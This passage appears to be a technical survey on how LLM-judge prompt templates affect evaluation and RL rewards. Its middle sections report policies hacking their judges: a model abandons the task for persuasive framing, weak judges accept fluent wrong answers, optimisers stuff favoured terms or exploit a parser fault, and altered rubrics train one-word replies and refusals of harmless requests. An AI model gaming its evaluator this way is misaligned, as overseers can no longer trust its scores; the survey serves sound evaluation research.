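Uniform shifts are not harmless when the pipeline applies a pass mark. If answers scoring 7 or more earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, scores of 6, 7 and 8 give advantages of −1.15, 0.58 and 0.58. If every score rises by a point, all three answers pass and the policy learns nothing from the group. The top of the scale can cause a similar problem. If the judge cannot score above 9, the same one-point shift would turn 7, 8 and 9 into 8, 9 and 9.

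Training depends on the order of answers to the same question, so the stable averages and system rankings described earlier offer little reassurance. Xu and colleagues' rotation test is more relevant, because reordering the score levels sometimes changed which of four answers ranked first. *EvoRS* (2026) makes the related point that a judge with high accuracy on a fixed test set may still fail to separate the answers a policy produces later in training.

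Pairwise judges can also supply rewards for a group of answers, for example by scoring each answer on the share of the others it beats. Comparing all pairs among 16 answers takes 120 calls. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges the answers in a ring and compares only neighbours, which takes 16 calls. Each answer appears once in each position, so a constant bias towards one position helps all answers equally.

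### Flipped labels and their direction

With preference labels, the effect of rewording a template depends on how many labels flip and whether the flips tend to favour the same kind of answer. As with win rates, flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains a long answer and a short one, and the judge picks each kind in 500 pairs under the original template. If a rewording flips 50 labels each way, the split stays even. If it instead flips 100 labels towards short answers, they win 600 pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels learns to favour short answers at odds of 1.5 to 1.

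Random flips do less damage. If a judge would prefer one kind of answer 80% of the time and a tenth of all labels flip at random, the share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The labels still favor the same kind of answer, and more data can compensate for the weaker preference.

### Policies that learned their judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) compared the scores that policies got from the judge used to train them with their scores from a stronger judge. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They then used the smaller judges to train three policies and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

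When the training judge gave its score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned its maximum score of 9, but by then their scores from GPT-OSS-120B had fallen. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Policies trained by reasoning judges scored well with both judges, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had stopped doing the task. Instead, it surrounded its reply with text that persuaded judges the reply was right. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5. A stronger judge therefore can't be relied on to catch a policy that has learned to fool a weaker one.

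The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how GPT-OSS-120B would score the policies trained with them. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100). Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave lower scores to the policies trained with the larger judge.

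These experiments mainly varied the judge and how it was trained. In one variant, the researchers also added criteria for each question to the prompt. This raised the larger judge's agreement to 89.7, but the policies still exploited it. After training, the researchers changed the format, content and structure of GPT-OSS-120B's prompt and added rules against the exploit, but GPT-OSS-120B still didn't detect it. The policy had evidently found an error that the judge makes under many templates (m in the formula above), so a new wording would not have exposed it.

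In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics. The judge graded each solution as right or wrong without access to the correct answer. Wang varied the judge model but kept the prompt wording fixed. The table gives results on 200 held-out problems after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Policy | Policy's accuracy | Answers the judge accepted |
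|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The judges accepted more answers while accuracy stayed level or fell. Many of the wrong answers they accepted were fluent solutions with a slip, such as a mistake in the final sum. As a control, Wang trained the same policies on the true labels. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges caused its flat accuracy when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy had no clear gain even with true labels, so the judges don't explain its failure to improve, although the weaker judges probably caused its losses.

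Lyu and colleagues asked in November which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find first. They tracked 14 kinds of answer that contain no real solution but that some judges accept. Their prediction, which they call exposure, is

answers per step × how often the policy writes this kind × how often the judge accepts it

The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of exploit with the highest exposure appeared first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often appeared first in only six of them.

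The starting policy wrote exploitative answers only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers added examples of them to its earlier training. Control runs without those examples showed no exploitation. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is 2.47, but if six do, each has an advantage of only 0.54.

Each of the seven judges had its own prompt, so the study doesn't isolate the template's effect. But the formula suggests how wording could matter. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. One kind of empty answer makes up 4% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns about 6.1 rewards per step. A second kind makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. If a reworded template cut the first kind's acceptance rate to 20%, that kind would earn only about 2.0, and the policy would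 probably find the second kind first.

An optimiser can also fit a judge without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026), a field report, describes a program that rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its score. One judge, which checked whether the agent's reasons matched those of human reviewers, gave a lot of weight to certain terms, and the optimiser made the agent use them in every answer. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. Neither the judge nor its template varied, so the preference for those terms could have come from either. This is also a single case, from test suites that mostly had fewer than 20 items.

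In another study of prompt optimisation, the gain also appeared under a judge not used in training. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) re-scored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different model family than the training judges. The improvement was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under those judges.

Results for trained policies are mixed as well. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy with a Gemini judge and tested it on 81 prompts. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 under that judge, but only from 25 to 26 under GPT-5.4-mini. The second judge scored newly generated answers, so chance differences in the answers may explain part of the gap. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. Training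 on automatic rewards can therefore improve a policy, even if part of the measured gain is not real.

### Policies trained with different templates

In an early test from 2023, Lee and colleagues trained two summarising policies that differed only in the prompt used to generate the labels. The base prompt asked which summary was better, while the other gave detailed instructions and asked for reasoning first. Human raters preferred the policy trained with the base prompt in 41% of comparisons, or 45% after a correction for length.

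The detailed prompt's labels agreed with human preferences slightly more often than the other prompt's (78.0% vs. 76.1%). The reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% vs. 77.9%) but produced the better policy. Each prompt had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. The prompts also differed far more than paraphrases do.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that rubric wording can affect the policy trained on a judge's labels. The researchers chose an altered rubric to maintain the judge's agreement with human labels on one dataset, the benchmark, while lowering it on another, the target. A single judge, Qwen3-14B, labelled the same pairs under the original and altered rubrics, and the researchers trained a LLaMA-3-8B policy on each set of labels. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the two policies.

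| Training and test data | Judge's agreement with people, original → altered rubric | Win rate of the altered-rubric policy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, benchmark | 72.8% → 73.2% | 43.1% |
| Helpfulness, target | 61.9% → 52.4% | 40.2% |
| Harmlessness, benchmark | 67.4% → 69.1% | 33.7% |
| Harmlessness, target | 69.8% → 62.7% | 41.7% |

The benchmark rows matter most here because the judge agreed with people slightly more often under the altered rubric, but the resulting policies were worse. Verdict flips that consistently favoured the same kinds of answer would explain this. In the reported examples, the altered rubrics favoured very short answers and refusals, and the policies learned to give one-word replies and to refuse harmless requests.

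The researchers searched for a rubric that would shift the judge's preferences, so these results show a possible effect of wording rather than the expected effect of an ordinary rewrite. They also tried rubrics rewritten without feedback on the results. Agreement on the four target datasets fell by 2.1 to 4.7 points, but they trained no policies on the labels from those rubrics.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested more ordinary changes by training two small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using the same criteria but different answer formats for the judge. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the policies from 0 to 1 on four test sets. The averages below are calculated from the published scores. For comparison, the last row shows the effect of changing the judge model.

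| Change | Average effect on the policy's score | Largest effect | Comparisons in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | +0.007 | +0.032 | 10 of 16 |
| Explanation after the verdict instead of before | +0.009 | +0.044 | 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call instead of one per call | −0.008 | −0.039 | 6 of 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B as the judge instead of Qwen2.5-3B | +0.011 | +0.032 | 7 of 8 |

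On average, each format change had nearly as large an effect as replacing the judge with a much larger one. But all the effects are small, and many are no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. For comparison, *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) kept one rubric and trained policies with five different judges. The policies' scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339.

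Ratings may help training because they leave fewer ties within a group of answers. If six of eight answers get the same score and the other two each get a different one, 15 of the 28 pairs are ties. Ratings reduced the share of ties in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, yet they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons.

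Putting the explanation last helped mainly with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, where the average gain was 0.018. There was almost no gain with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty explanation and then follow it. By contrast, Wahi found that putting the explanation first raised a stronger model's exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%.

Changing the rubric during training may also help. In *LegalEvolver* (2026), a system for predicting legal judgments, policies did worse when the initial rubrics stayed fixed than when the researchers updated them using the policy's own attempts as it improved. The updates changed the content of the criteria, so the result is little evidence about the effect of wording alone.

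### An experiment that would isolate wording

None of these studies trains policies under two paraphrases of one judge prompt and then scores them under a third. The claim that policies learn the quirks of a particular wording therefore rests on separate findings that rewording changes verdicts and that policies exploit a judge's consistent errors. The inference is reasonable, but the errors that wording adds may be too small or too irregular for a policy to learn. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the exploit that kept working after every change of prompt also suggests that policies may find the judge's general weaknesses first.

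A direct test would start with two templates, A and B, that human annotators have checked for equivalent meaning. Researchers would train several policies with each template, using the same judge, data and starting model. They would then score every policy's answers under both templates. The scores below are invented.

| | Scored with A | Scored with B |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained with A | 8.4 | 7.6 |
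| Policies trained with B | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The policies trained with A lose 0.8 points when the template changes, but most of that loss could simply mean that B is stricter. The advantage of being scored with the training template is

½ × [(8.4 + 7.8) − (7.6 + 8.0)] = 0.3

This calculation cancels out differences in how strict the templates are and how strong the policies are overall. A value clearly above zero would mean that the policies had learned something specific to the template they were trained with. Scoring the same answers with a third template and with human raters would then show whether quality had suffered.

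Training is itself random, so the comparison needs repeated runs. In the rating comparison from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the median standard deviation between runs was 0.006. If that held here, detecting a difference of 0.007 between the two groups of policies would take about six runs per template, since the standard error would be

0.006 × √(2/6) = 0.0035

Researchers could also test this without new training by taking a policy's saved answers from several points in a finished run and scoring them again with paraphrases of the training template. If the score rose faster under the original wording than under the paraphrases, the difference would be a first estimate of how much the policy had learned from the wording alone.

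## Does averaging over templates, or tuning one, solve the problem?

Averaging and tuning each solve only part of the problem. Averaging over several templates removes much of the error caused by any one template's wording, but not the mistakes the judge makes under every template. Tuning a template against human labels can reduce both kinds of error, but with few labels, much of the improvement may not carry over to new items.

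### What averaging removes

In the notation used for training rewards, the score that an answer gets from template k on call r is

score = q + m + t_k + e_kr

where q is the answer's quality, m the judge's shared error, t_k the template's own error and e_kr the variation between calls. Suppose the template errors have variance σ_t², the call errors have variance σ_e², and all are independent. The average of K template errors then has variance σ_t²/K, and the average of KR call errors has variance σ_e²/(KR). For K templates with R calls each,

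variance of the mean = σ_t²/K + σ_e²/(KR)

Neither term includes the shared error m, which shifts every score by the same amount. The typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore the square root of the sum of m² and this variance.

The table spends 12 calls in three ways, for a five-point scale with σ_t = 0.3, σ_e = 0.6 and m = 0.4.

| Design | Template part | Call part | Standard deviation | Typical error, including m |
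|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 1 call | 0.0900 | 0.3600 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1 template, 12 calls | 0.0900 | 0.0300 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 3 templates, 4 calls each | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 12 templates, 1 call each | 0.0075 | 0.0300 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The call part of the variance is the same however 12 calls are divided among templates, so using more templates lowers the total variance without adding calls. Measuring the call and template parts separately still requires repeated calls with the same template. No number of templates would bring the typical error below 0.4.

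For a benchmark average over N items, the variance becomes

σ_item²/N + σ_t²/K + σ_it²/(NK) + σ_e²/(NKR)

where σ_t² now covers only the template's effect on all items alike, and σ_it² covers effects that differ from item to item. Adding items shrinks every term except σ_t²/K. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a fuller version that includes several judges. In simulations on Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one template contained the average over all judges and templates only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches. They did better with 100 matches, because more data narrowed the interval around the result of a single set-up.

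The formula treats all templates as equally sound, and one broken template can spoil an average. In a test of models answering multiple-choice questions, Messing found that differences among four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average. A fifth prompt didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

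### Has anyone tested it on judges?

Evaluators first discussed averaging over prompts for models that answer questions. *State of What Art?* (2024) proposed measuring a model's robustness by its average result over a large collection of prompts. For choosing a model to build on, it proposed comparing the results each model gets when using its own best prompt.

Messing later tested averaging on LLM judges. Three judges scored 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, and each judge used five templates. Averaging all 15 combinations raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated on a five-point scale, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly. These gains come from combining judges as well as templates.

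If a developer submits 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best score, luck alone will raise that score. The table gives the expected increase in points on the Elo scale, which Chatbot Arena uses for its ratings.

| Scoring method | Expected boost |
|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 template | 56 |
| 1 judge, 5 templates | 46 |
| 3 judges, 1 template | 46 |
| 3 judges, 5 templates | 32 |
| Human votes | 45 |

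Five templates with one judge therefore did as much good as three judges with one template, though they took more calls.

On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing reports that template wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge. Another 12.4% came from templates affecting the judges differently. These shares seem to apply to scores averaged over all three judges and five templates, because that reading roughly reproduces the paper's projected reductions in standard error. If so, averaging over 15 combinations has already shrunk the 12.4% part, and with one judge and one template it would be larger than the part due to the judge (12.4 × 15 = 186, against 43.8 × 3 = 131). Compared with that single pairing, using five templates would cut the standard error by about a fifth, and using three judges instead would cut it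 by nearly two-fifths. The paper projects a cut of 49% for three of each, at nine times the cost.

Other studies also find that much of the error comes from the judge, so averaging over templates can remove less of it. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in how strict judges are overall accounted for more than 94% of benchmark variance at the default setting. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to some strategies suiting some judges better than others. For an evaluator with a single judge, the last two combine to 6.8%, not far below the judge's 8.7%, although these strategies differ by more than wording.

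There is little evidence for averaging over templates in training. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) rewarded each step of a mathematical solution for making the correct answer more likely and wrong answers less likely. They averaged that reward over four templates to reduce the influence of wording. But the templates were prompts for solving the problem, not for judging a solution, and they did not compare four templates with one. They used the rewards to train a model that picks the best of several solutions, and did not try the rewards in reinforcement learning.

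### When does voting beat a single call?

Averaging numerical scores usually helps. In the test by Lail and Markham described earlier, averaging eight calls with one template raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nearly 10 points, and three calls gave about 70% of that gain. Eight calls cost five times as much as one, because the service charged for the prompt only once. Ties, which counted as errors, fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so breaking ties could explain the whole gain. Averaging raised accuracy even at temperature zero, from 72.5% to 77.1%, because repeated calls still varied.

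Voting on a winner can lower accuracy in two ways. One is by producing ties that count as no decision. In the earlier example of four votes, a single call in a random order would be right 60% of the time. The vote was right less than half the time when ties counted as no decision, but about two-thirds of the time when a coin toss settled them.

Voting can also lower accuracy when the judge is usually wrong on some items, because it makes the judge's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on half the items and 35% of the time on the rest. A single call is then right 65% of the time overall. A majority of three calls is right 99.3% of the time on the easier items but only 28.2% of the time on the others, or 63.7% overall.

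Feng and colleagues tested whether calls on 40 items could be used to choose between a single call and a four-call vote (two templates, each in both orders). They made this choice separately for each combination of judge, temperature and tie rule. On 120 new items, the chosen method was 5.89 points more accurate than the other, averaged over five combinations (95% interval 4.48 to 7.30).

That figure compares the chosen method with the rejected one, which few evaluators would use by default. Over all eight combinations, choosing from measurements beat always voting by 3.36 points, but it beat always making one call by only 0.88 points. An evaluator who counts ties as wrong therefore loses little by always making one call. Voting is more useful when a missing verdict does less harm than a wrong one.

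It mattered less how Feng and colleagues spread the four calls over templates. In theory, four templates used once each, two per order, give a steadier result than two templates in both orders if

prompt component > interaction component

For Qwen at temperature zero, the two components were almost equal, so neither design had a real advantage. In ten settings, the accuracy of the design the researchers chose in advance was always within 1.77 points of both fixed designs.

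### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge's most likely verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45, and gives another answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The likeliest score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.45 and 3.6. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open models and found that the average was more accurate than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

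The probabilities also help when the two answer orders disagree. Suppose a judge prefers X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Taking the more likely verdict in each order gives each answer one vote, which is a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives X 0.65, so X wins. On RewardBench, combining the orders before picking a verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, with a tie earning half a point. This needs no calls beyond the usual two, but the evaluator must have access to the model's token probabilities.

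Asking for reasoning first leaves less information in these probabilities, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge writes the score. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the average spread of GPT-4o's distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When the researchers used the average of the judges' score distributions, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons.

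Wang and colleagues did not test reworded templates. Using probabilities should prevent a tiny shift from flipping a verdict, but it would not remove a large one. Feng and colleagues provide some evidence of this. *TrustJudge*, which averages label probabilities over both orders, removed the conflicts between orders on 120 items. Templates still disagreed by 2.4 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Gemma after the researchers subtracted random variation, and doubling the number of calls barely changed this disagreement.

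### Tuning a template against human labels

Tuning can correct errors that averaging cannot. A new criterion may reduce m by fixing a mistake that the judge makes under every existing template. But the evaluator risks picking a template that happens to suit the labelled items.

A small set of labels makes this likely. Suppose ten templates each agree with people on 60% of items. If each is tested on 15 items, its measured rate has a standard error of 12.6 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to reach about 79%. With 500 items, it would appear to reach about 63%. Real templates are tested on the same items and so share some of their errors, which would make the exaggeration smaller.

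Wahi's field report describes a drop of this kind. The judge rated code directories from 1 to 5, and tuning its prompt on 15 of them brought exact agreement with the labels to 80%. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If its verdicts on the first 15 didn't change, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 labels, or 41%. Part of the drop may come from the labels themselves, since senior engineers labelled the 15 and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the 39.

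An automatic search will also exploit faults in the scoring program. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The parser couldn't read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 for each. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the placeholder.

Tuning a prompt on more labels doesn't guarantee that it will work as well on new items. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a prompt on 540 labelled items with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 on those items to 0.350 on 108 held-out items. With the same prompt, another model, Kimi, scored 0.712 and 0.711, so the held-out items were probably not harder in general.

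Some tuning procedures include safeguards. *AutoRefine* (2026) tunes judges of code on 125 to 127 items for at most five rounds and uses a separate set of items to select the final prompt. It also limits the prompt's length and pairs every new reason to fail an answer with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't become steadily stricter. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also uses held-out items, but only ten, so its improvement in alignment from 0.80 to 0.86 is weak evidence.

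*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) reports the largest search, which compared 4,480 judge configurations combining 80 prompts with seven open-weight models and several settings. It tested every configuration on 400 instructions, the best 1,200 configurations on 1,200 instructions, and the best 400 on 3,548. The search took roughly four million judgments and cost about $2,000. On 3,000 new instructions, tuning lowered the cost per judgment but did not improve agreement with people. The best large judge agreed with them 49% of the time, compared with 50% for Arena-Hard's template with GPT-4o mini, which cost more than twice as much per judgment.

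The 80 prompts differed in structural features such as output format and whether the judge explained its verdict, so the search is weak evidence about the effect of phrasing. Prompts that worked well for one large model tended to work for other large models, but less so for small ones. An evaluator who changes the judge may need to tune the prompt again.

### The case for freezing one template

Freezing the template makes results comparable over time, because scores can't rise just from a more lenient wording. It also saves calls, since evaluators don't have to judge old models again, and publishing the template gives other teams a standard to follow. Choi and colleagues argue that fully rewording or restructuring a template creates a new measuring instrument, whose reliability the evaluator must check again.

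The objection to freezing a template is that if its wording favours one system's style, every rerun will favour that system too. Collecting more data does not remove this bias. Messing projects that with 3,464 votes per model, publishing the best of 27 versions would raise a model's score by 10 Elo points under human voting and by 41 under one judge with one template. Averaging over three judges and five templates would reduce the 41-point gain to 7.

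Scores stay comparable as long as the procedure stays the same, and the procedure can include several templates. An evaluator can publish and freeze four templates as easily as one. Assigning each template to a fixed quarter of the questions takes no more judge calls than using a single template, and the variance from a template's effect on all items still falls to σ_t²/4. Individual verdicts become no more reliable, however, and every model's answer to a given question must be judged with the same template.

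### Choosing a remedy

The best choice depends on how often the evaluator will use the result and whether individual verdicts matter. For the first two uses, the table assumes 500 questions judged pairwise in both orders, and for training it assumes a run of 76,800 separately scored answers.

| Use | Suitable remedy | Calls | Calls with one template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off comparison of two systems | Average four templates on every question | 4,000 | 1,000 |
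| Long-running leaderboard | Freeze four templates and divide the questions among them | 1,000 per new model | 1,000 per new model |
| Training reward | Draw one of several templates at random for each question | 76,800 | 76,800 |

For a one-off comparison, using four templates also shows whether the winner depends on the wording. Tuning is harder to justify here because the evaluator would need human labels for a template that nobody will use again. It makes more sense for a leaderboard, which can use the tuned template to judge many models, provided the tuning finishes before the templates are frozen. Five rounds on about 126 items, as in *AutoRefine*, take about 630 judge calls, plus calls for validation and for the model that edits the prompt.

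The suggestion for training follows from the formulas but has not been tested directly. If the template changes from question to question, t_k no longer favours the same kind of answer at every step, so the policy gains less from fitting one wording. All answers to the same question should share a template, because differences in strictness between templates would otherwise distort their ranking. Averaging four templates for every answer would make each reward less variable but increase the number of calls in the run to 307,200. With either method, the policy can still exploit m.

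Using the judge's probabilities to compute an average score adds no calls, but it could cause a problem in training. These averages rarely tie exactly, and GRPO magnifies tiny differences between answers that would otherwise tie. If the template's wording caused those differences, the policy would be trained on more of the template's error.
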